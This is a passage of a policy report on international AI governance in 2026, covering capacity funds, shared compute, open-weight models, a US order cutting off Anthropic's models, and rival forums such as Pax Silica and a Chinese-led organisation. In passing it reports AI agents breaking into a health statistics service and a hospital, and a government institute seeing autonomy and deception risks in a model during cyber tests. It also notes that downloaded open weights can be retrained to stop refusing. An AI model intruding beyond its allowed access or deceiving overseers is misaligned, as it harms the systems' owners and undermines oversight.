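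The comparison suggests that the world can afford the fund, but it also shows that the fund could not help poor countries compete at the frontier.

It is much weaker evidence that the fund is too small for its purpose. The four companies are building enough capacity to serve customers around the world, including in Nairobi and Dhaka, while the fund would pay for a modest start in each country. The companies also expect to earn their money back, which donors do not. And $740 billion is the upper end of their planned spending, which includes things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It makes more sense to judge the fund by what a ministry could do with $11 million to $33 million, which is a lot as long as someone pays for electricity and salaries after the fund closes.

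### Money promised and money paid

In April 2025, a summit in Kigali resolved to establish a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, 20 times Guterres's target. Three months later, Guterres warned in his report that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. He did not single out the African fund, but a summit resolution does not itself provide money.

| Scheme | Amount | Kind of commitment |
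|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Target; recommendations still to come in July 2026 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Summit resolution, April 2025 |
| EU's InvestAI | €200 billion | Investment plan, mainly for Europe itself |
| Projects of development banks and individual governments | Varies | Already paying for some work |
| US Pax Fund | Three agreements of $1 million to $50 million each | Existing government money; call for applications in July 2026 |

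The smallest sums are the most dependable. Development banks and individual governments already pay for some projects, including Artificial Intelligence for Development, a programme that Canada and Britain support. But development banks mostly lend, so a tier 0 country would be borrowing to buy chips that may never earn enough to repay the loan. The American money is also real, but Tanner and colleagues report that it will pay for a platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

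The coverage is also uneven. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the schemes announced by mid-2025. Ten are among the least developed countries, and the other 38 are landlocked or small island states. Several funders could also pay for the same popular project. To prevent this, Guterres proposes a coordination platform where funders would compare plans every quarter. The platform would not hold any money.

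The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the COP31 climate negotiations, recognises that developing countries need finance, data, computing power and skills to use AI for climate action. It is a voluntary promise that creates "no new obligations".

### Shared processors and donated services

Participants at the Bridgetown summit wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. Sharing makes sense because few small countries would keep their own chips busy. If ten Caribbean states each needed 100 chips for one week in five, they would have to buy 1,000 chips to work separately but only 200 if they took turns, plus some spare capacity for weeks when several had urgent work.

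Countries that pool computing power would have to agree on a host country with reliable electricity, whose laws would apply to the machines. Another member's health ministry might not be allowed to send patient records there. The members would also need a rule for sharing the chips in emergencies, since a hurricane could mean that every member needs them in the same week. The chips would probably be American designs subject to American export rules, so pooling would make computing power cheaper but would not make the region self-sufficient.

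Companies can also contribute services instead of money. Guterres suggests matching poorer countries with firms that offer computing credits or training at cost or below market rates, and he acknowledges in his report that these firms would get access to new markets and talent in return. A ministry that builds its chatbot with one company's free credits may find it expensive to switch providers when the credits run out. Some of this support could go through a UN-supported network of training and cooperation centres. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026, according to Global Issues.

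Company executives have a more prominent role in the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and the ITU's secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched it on 2 July 2026, and it first met six days later. According to Tanner and colleagues, its political members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Its executive members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

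The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission of the ITU and UNESCO, which sets targets and publishes reports but does not build networks. If the new body works the same way, its value will depend on how its members act on its targets and reports. Bringing Nvidia and Togo together could help, because Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips and Togo rarely has a chance to ask for them. But Nvidia also profits when governments decide they need more chips, so the commission is poorly suited to judging whether they do.

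### The second thematic brief: frontier models are not the only route

The UN's scientific panel addressed that question in its second thematic brief in November 2026, saying that a country should start with the problem it wants to solve and then choose the technology. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. The table applies these routes to a ministry in a lower-income country, which would probably build something small.

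| Route | What the ministry needs | Who could cut it off | Who could stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's model, used over the internet | Connection, fees, staff to check answers | The company or its government | The company, by closing accounts |
| An open-weight model on local or rented machines | Chips, engineers, local data | Nobody, unless the machines are rented | Nobody, once others have copies |
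| A small model built for one task | Good local data, specialists, modest computing power | Nobody abroad, if it runs locally | The ministry, if it keeps the model to itself |

The panel finds that data receives the least investment, although it has the highest reuse value. A carefully checked collection of spoken Chichewa could help a health chatbot this year and a farming service next year, and it would still be useful after both had moved to a newer model. Chips lose value every year, but funders who want visible results may still prefer to pay for them.

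Programs for a single task already have documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. By contrast, the panel considers it uncertain how frontier models affect productivity across whole economies. It also repeats that access alone does not guarantee benefits.

The panel goes too far, at least in Xinhua's summary, when it concludes that countries can therefore "sidestep many AI risks". A ministry that uses only a small model avoids the mistakes of a large one, but it can still be the victim of somebody else's frontier system, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent entered its health statistics service. Defending against such a system may take a model of similar ability, which a program for reading eye scans does not have.

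### Open-weight models: independence without recall

Open-weight models appeal to governments that do not want to depend on a supplier. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, lists the main advantages. More governments and companies can adapt them to local needs, students can learn by experimenting with them, and independent experts can look for biases and weaknesses. Patient records can also stay in the country. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* adds that researchers can run the models locally instead of sending each request to a company.

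This independence has limits. The ministry still needs chips and engineers, and the developer may keep its next version closed. But the copy the ministry already has will keep working.

Letting people download a model's weights also makes misuse harder to stop. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse suspicious requests and close a criminal's account. It can do neither once the criminal has downloaded the weights, and the criminal can retrain the model to stop refusing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, when it is too late to recall the model.

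As defenders of open release often argue, one more model adds little danger if similar ones are already available. But if every developer reasons this way, they can use each release to justify the next, and freely available models become more capable without anyone having decided that they should. Transformer reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models within weeks of a comparable one that its developer had assessed, but did not present similar evaluations of their own.

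*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course with several levels of openness. It says developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. Developers would bear the burden of proof, as they would under the licensing that Bengio proposed to the Security Council. Most countries could not check that evidence themselves, so they would depend on foreign testers even for models meant to make them independent.

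The trade-off is easier for most everyday uses than for the most capable models. A chatbot that reminds women of clinic appointments can run on a model well behind the frontier, and releasing such a model adds little to what criminals already have. Governments could support the open release of these models and still want strict tests for any model that can find serious software flaws. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends a similar approach, in which public bodies buy from European open-weight developers while Europe also builds defences against powerful models that it does not control. Malawi buys too little software to support an industry this way, but a group of African governments might be able to.

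### The American order of June 2026

Events in June 2026 showed the risk of depending on a supplier. On 2 June, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Taken literally, this would include foreigners working for American companies. Anthropic then disabled Mythos 5 and its sister model, Claude Fable 5, for all users, including Americans, according to The National.

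President Trump cited national security as the reason for the order. The models' ability to find weaknesses was a serious concern, since cybersecurity experts feared that Mythos could greatly strengthen attacks on banks. But Trump also called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", which made it harder for other governments to judge how much of the order was about security. On 5 June he had signed a memorandum that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think the security reason was exaggerated. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after 19 days.

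The G7 leaders met in France during those 19 days. European governments were expected to avoid the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and ask for access instead. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in the two sides' "mutual interest" because their financial systems are connected. German chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries and hoped for close coordination with Washington, but added that Europe had to catch up. In India, the order led to calls for the country to develop its own AI faster.

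Diplomats discussed giving a group of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the most advanced American models. This would help G7 members find flaws in their own systems before an attacker did. It would probably do nothing for countries such as Malawi, whose banks and ministries run much of the same software with far fewer people to repair it. Delegates at a Shanghai conference in July similarly warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

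### Is it safer to limit access or to share it?

There is a strong security case for limiting access to a model that can attack as well as defend. Each additional user might misuse it or have their account stolen. If a few trusted organisations get the model first, they can repair important software before criminals have the same tool. There was also reason to be careful with Mythos 5 itself, because Britain's AI Security Institute found alarming behaviour during cyber tests in July. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the institute said this was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

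Nationality is a crude way to set the limit, though. The June order excluded NATO's defenders along with any foreign criminals, but it would not have excluded an American criminal. Flaws in widely used software also affect American companies, whoever finds them, so shutting out foreign defenders can leave Americans less safe.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that dependence is itself a danger. Europe's best cyber defence came from a private company, and a foreign government could withdraw it at any time. Countries that rely on foreign models accept this risk, but those that avoid them may fall behind economically and militarily. They propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. New methods could let data centres in several countries train one model together, though nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the largest scale. Pooling would also not add chips,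 and Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States.

Such a partnership would give its members a say in how developers train and test the model, which customers do not have. But it would also add another competitor at the frontier, and the two researchers accept that it would not automatically be safer. Countries outside the partnership would still be customers, with one more supplier to choose from.

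A government may have good reason to cut off a model that turns out to be dangerous, though the power to do so is also threatening. Mia Mottley wanted Barbados to be able to switch off foreign models in an emergency, and the June order showed that Washington could already cut models off. A government's partners would find a cut-off easier to accept if the government published the grounds for cut-offs in advance, exempted defenders it had already vetted and gave hospitals and other essential services time to move to another model.

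Customers can prepare too. A health ministry that normally uses a foreign company's best model could test an older open-weight model in its patients' languages and keep it ready on a local machine. This model's answers would probably be worse, but the clinic could stay open for 19 days.

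## Rival and overlapping forums

Governments can hedge diplomatically by joining rival forums. In late June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Three weeks later its minister for AI was in Shanghai to sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Kazakhstan also has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission and, like every UN member, a vote in the General Assembly.

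Political scientists call a set of bodies like this a regime complex, a term Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced in a 2004 study of the rules on plant genetic resources. The institutions in a regime complex cover overlapping parts of one subject, and none has authority over the rest. For example, nobody can order the OECD and the Council of Europe to use the same definitions.

### How the OECD's definition of AI spread

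The most successful case is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". ChatGPT made this seem outdated, because a chatbot writes text and can learn goals in training that nobody specified. In November 2023 the OECD's members added "content" to the list of outputs and accepted that a system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit".

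At the time, EU lawmakers were still revising a 2021 proposal that defined AI by listing programming techniques, including common statistical methods. They replaced the list with most of the OECD's wording. A few months later, the Council of Europe's negotiators also adopted most of that wording for the treaty they had been drafting, and California's frontier AI law uses similar terms.

Shared membership made it easier to agree on a definition of AI. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 states belong to the OECD, and 27 of the OECD's 38 members belong to the Council of Europe, so many of the governments had already approved the wording. The definition was also easy to accept because a government can agree on what AI is and still regulate it as it likes. Agreeing on risk classes would change what each company has to do, and those classes still differ.

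Bodies also pass work to others that have the staff to do it. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, so it gave the monitoring of its Hiroshima code to the OECD, which has also housed the Global Partnership on AI since 2024. This arrangement works only while G7 leaders stay interested. The OECD launched its new reporting form in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts the following month did not mention the Hiroshima process.

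Ideas sometimes pass between rivals without any formal arrangement. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. American and Chinese experts also sit on the same AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. Some participants expected the two countries to split over standards for AI agents, where a common standard would be most useful after the break-ins of 2026.

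### The American position: trusted partners and adoption

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official nonetheless saw benefits in working with partners on some issues, though not through international governing bodies.

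The United States is also willing to use a nearly universal institution to promote AI adoption. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announces a new World Bank fund to help countries overcome barriers to using AI. It also promises technical volunteers through the Peace Corps and a scheme to include partner countries' AI companies in American export packages. The United States therefore seems to object to bodies that might write rules, whatever their size.

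Pax Silica is the main vehicle for this policy. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). It had 24 signatories by June 2026. On 15 November ten of them, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience, but none specifically on loss of control or everyday harm.

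The funding is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department said in March it intended to allocate $250 million. The department had offered up to $50 million for the cargo project in Panama, but the project's public listing put its estimated total funding at $0. As of 17 November, the outlet could not confirm that anyone had received an award.

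The second vehicle, the AI Opportunity Partnership, began as a bilateral statement with India in February 2026. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a wider version, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is about a page long. The signatories favour "a pro-growth regulatory environment", joint exports of AI and more private investment in data centres. They "aim", "plan", "seek" and "intend" to pursue these goals, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken a promise. The statement mentions "secure and trusted" AI but names no specific harm.

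The American case is strongest on supply chains. A few companies make the machines and chips that all advanced AI depends on, and one blockade or export ban could stop production everywhere. The countries that host those companies can plan for this without asking 193 states. Pax Silica's members include the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles separately. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure supplies and new opportunities for European business as reasons for joining. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, argues more broadly in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) that innovation and investment are "the surest path to broad-based prosperity".

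The main criticism, even among sympathetic experts, is that the benefits of membership are unclear. Participants in the July discussion noted that there was no public roadmap, and said many signatories mostly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. This was reasonable, because the order that cut off Anthropic's models in June came less than two weeks before the Pax Silica summit.

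Others object to the control the group could exert. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) mentions the view that Pax Silica is a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle". That criticism is predictable from a Chinese state newspaper but not obviously wrong. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a hub planned there as part of the project, which would be the size of about 3,000 football fields.

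### The Chinese position: the UN, access and a new organisation

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In October 2023 it supported UN talks on an international AI institution, and in 2024 it led the General Assembly's resolution on capacity-building. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025.

Twenty-nine countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The signatories included Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Brazil also signed, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania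 and Togo, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). China became the first to ratify the agreement in November, when the organisation had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization plans to work mostly on access and compatibility. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Promoting safe and ethical AI is one of its objectives, but none of the listed functions involves testing models or investigating incidents.

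| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Partnership | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Non-binding statement | Agreement that states must ratify |
| Members | 24 in June 2026 | 35 | 29 at signing, 38 by November 2026 |
| Commitments | Cooperation on supply chains; five working groups | Support for growth-friendly rules, exports and investment | Common standards, wider access, open-source AI |
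| Money | $250 million intended, spending unconfirmed | None in the text | No budget in China's account of the signing |

The best argument for the organisation is that it invites countries that had little part in writing the earlier texts. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the organisation strengthens the voice of the Global South. It also points to the 5,000 places on AI training courses that the Shanghai conference produced for developing countries. Divided equally among the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, these would come to about 37 each, enough to staff a small regulator. China can also point to the free models its companies have released, which a ministry in another country can use today without waiting for either government to set up a working group.

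Participants in the July discussion were unimpressed by the organisation itself. They saw it as "more of an optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and thought open models had done more for other countries than Chinese diplomacy had. They also counted no Western members and few African ones. Whether African membership is low is debatable, since The Next Web counts ten African countries among the original 29, which is about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of the countries in Africa.

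A more basic problem is that the organisation is hard to reconcile with China's own position. China wants the UN to lead, but it has created a separate body, headquartered in Shanghai, to do standards work that the ITU already does. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so the UN was evidently not hostile. But the organisation has only 38 members, and the United States is not one of them, so it cannot give every country the seat that China says each should have. In its account of the agreement, China also promises AI development that is "beneficial, safe and fair" but does not mention human rights.

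### Which risks the G7, G20 and BRICS name

The older groups differ in what they call a risk. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code is the most specific. In it, the G7 asks developers to check whether their models have offensive cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, copy themselves, or train other models. The code also lists everyday harms such as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

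The G20 leaders' 2023 New Delhi declaration is more general. It names bias, privacy, transparency, safety and human oversight as subjects to address, but does not describe how a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They gave the UN the central role and concentrated on access, digital sovereignty, fair competition and harms such as biased systems and false information.

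Membership explains part of this. The G7 countries are rich, and most have their own AI companies or testing institutes. The G20 needs wording that the United States, China, India and Russia can all accept. But the G7 has had the same seven members throughout, so membership alone doesn't explain why its most detailed AI promises of 2026 concerned children. American policy had changed by then, and a text that didn't mention weapons was easier for everyone to sign. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but also signed the San Francisco Declaration, so BRICS is not simply a Chinese bloc.

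The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, or APEC, brought the United States and China together in Shenzhen in November 2026. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reports that China sought support beforehand for a statement combining safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy. The Chinese chair of the officials' meeting claimed "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

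On 19 November the leaders adopted a general text, the Shenzhen Outlook, and another on technology and jobs, People's Daily Online's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so the two powers could agree on a text about emerging technology, provided that its subject was employment, less than two months after their clash in the Security Council.

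The G20 had not yet produced any results in early December. Its leaders will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) reports that officials will hold their last preparatory meeting from 10 to 12 December. Ceballos's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) cites local experts who expected AI to be a major topic. However, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cites diplomatic sources who said in July that the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

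### Are many forums a strength?

Writing about climate change in 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of institutions can work better than one comprehensive treaty when governments want different things. Willing countries can go ahead, and a failure in one place does not stop work elsewhere. Events in AI governance give this argument some support. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel but stayed in the network of testing institutes, where its staff helped to write common principles. The Security Council took no decision in September, yet within two days Trump and Xi had approved a channel for AI incidents. An American veto might have ended all of this work if a single world body had been responsible for it.

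Specialisation also helps, because few people can both explain why two institutes got different scores from the same model and draft a right of appeal for a parent accused of fraud.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs disagreed in 2007, arguing that fragmentation mostly serves powerful states. A powerful state can take each question to the forum that suits it, or start a new one, while weaker states struggle to hold a coalition together across several venues. The United States and China have both done this, which is known as forum-shopping. The United States opposed rules from global bodies and found 34 countries to sign a statement favouring light regulation, while China praised the UN and built its own organisation.

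The summer 2026 calendar shows the burden on small delegations. It would have stretched even Chile, a high-income country with a much larger foreign ministry than Barbados. Chile belongs to the UN and APEC, and it joined Pax Silica in June. A Chilean official who followed all three would have been in Washington on 25 and 26 June, in Geneva from 6 to 10 July and at APEC's digital meetings in China from 23 to 25 July. That is ten days of meetings in 31, not counting travel. On 7 July the UN's Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the information society forum were all running in Geneva, so one person could not have covered all the meetings there.

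Duplication is a serious problem unless bodies copy from one another, as they did with the definition of AI. A company whose AI agents break into a hospital may have to describe the event differently to the EU and California, and the US–China channel could add a third version. A single organisation would not necessarily be better. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warned that being locked into a badly designed central body for AI could be worse than fragmentation. For example, a compute threshold written into a world treaty that year would be very hard to remove now.

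One speaker in the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. This could mean a shared calendar, a single incident form that every body accepts, and a rule that anyone proposing a new forum must first explain what the existing ones cannot do. None of these measures requires the United States to accept global governance, but they would need funding for staff.

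### Which risks need every country?

Scott Barrett's work on global public goods suggests that, when choosing between a small group of capable states and the UN, it is more useful to ask whose effort decides the result than whether a risk is frontier or everyday. One skilled team can sometimes solve a problem for everyone. Other problems depend on the least careful participant, so a single absent country can undo the work of the rest.

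| Task | Who has to take part | Closest existing forum | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tests for dangerous abilities | A few skilled institutes | Network of government testing institutes | China, and recent joint tests |
| Limiting frontier training | Every country able to do it, now chiefly the United States and China | US–China dialogue | An agreed limit and a way to verify it |
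| Warning of dangerous agents | Few senders, but every country as a recipient | US–China incident channel | A threshold, and a route to third countries |
| Stopping sexual images of children | Nearly every country, because websites can move | UN child safety pledge | Binding force and help with enforcement |
| Correcting biased public services | Each government at home | Council of Europe treaty | Ratifications and published error rates |

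The simple division works for tests but not for much else. The Netherlands can fix an unfair benefits system without an agreement with Peru, though a shared method might be useful. Illegal images need wide cooperation, because a site that one country shuts down can reopen in another. Limits on training could start with two governments, but others would have to join. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to train models as capable as today's best, and a single open-weight release from any of them could defeat a limit that everyone else obeyed.

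None of the existing small groups has both the right members and the right subject. The testing network works on frontier models but excludes China. The G20 and APEC include both the United States and China but mostly discuss growth. The Security Council also includes both countries and has the legal power, but either can block it. Pax Silica's members make or control much of the hardware that inspectors would need to track if governments ever limited frontier training. The group could help enforce such a limit, although its members have shown no sign of wanting one.

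A small group can also grow. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. They restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later set up a fund to pay for the change. Every UN member eventually joined. AI would be harder, because industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but a country that gave up a more capable model could not buy an equivalent. Still, the protocol's extra time and funding are close to what Pakistan and others now ask for.
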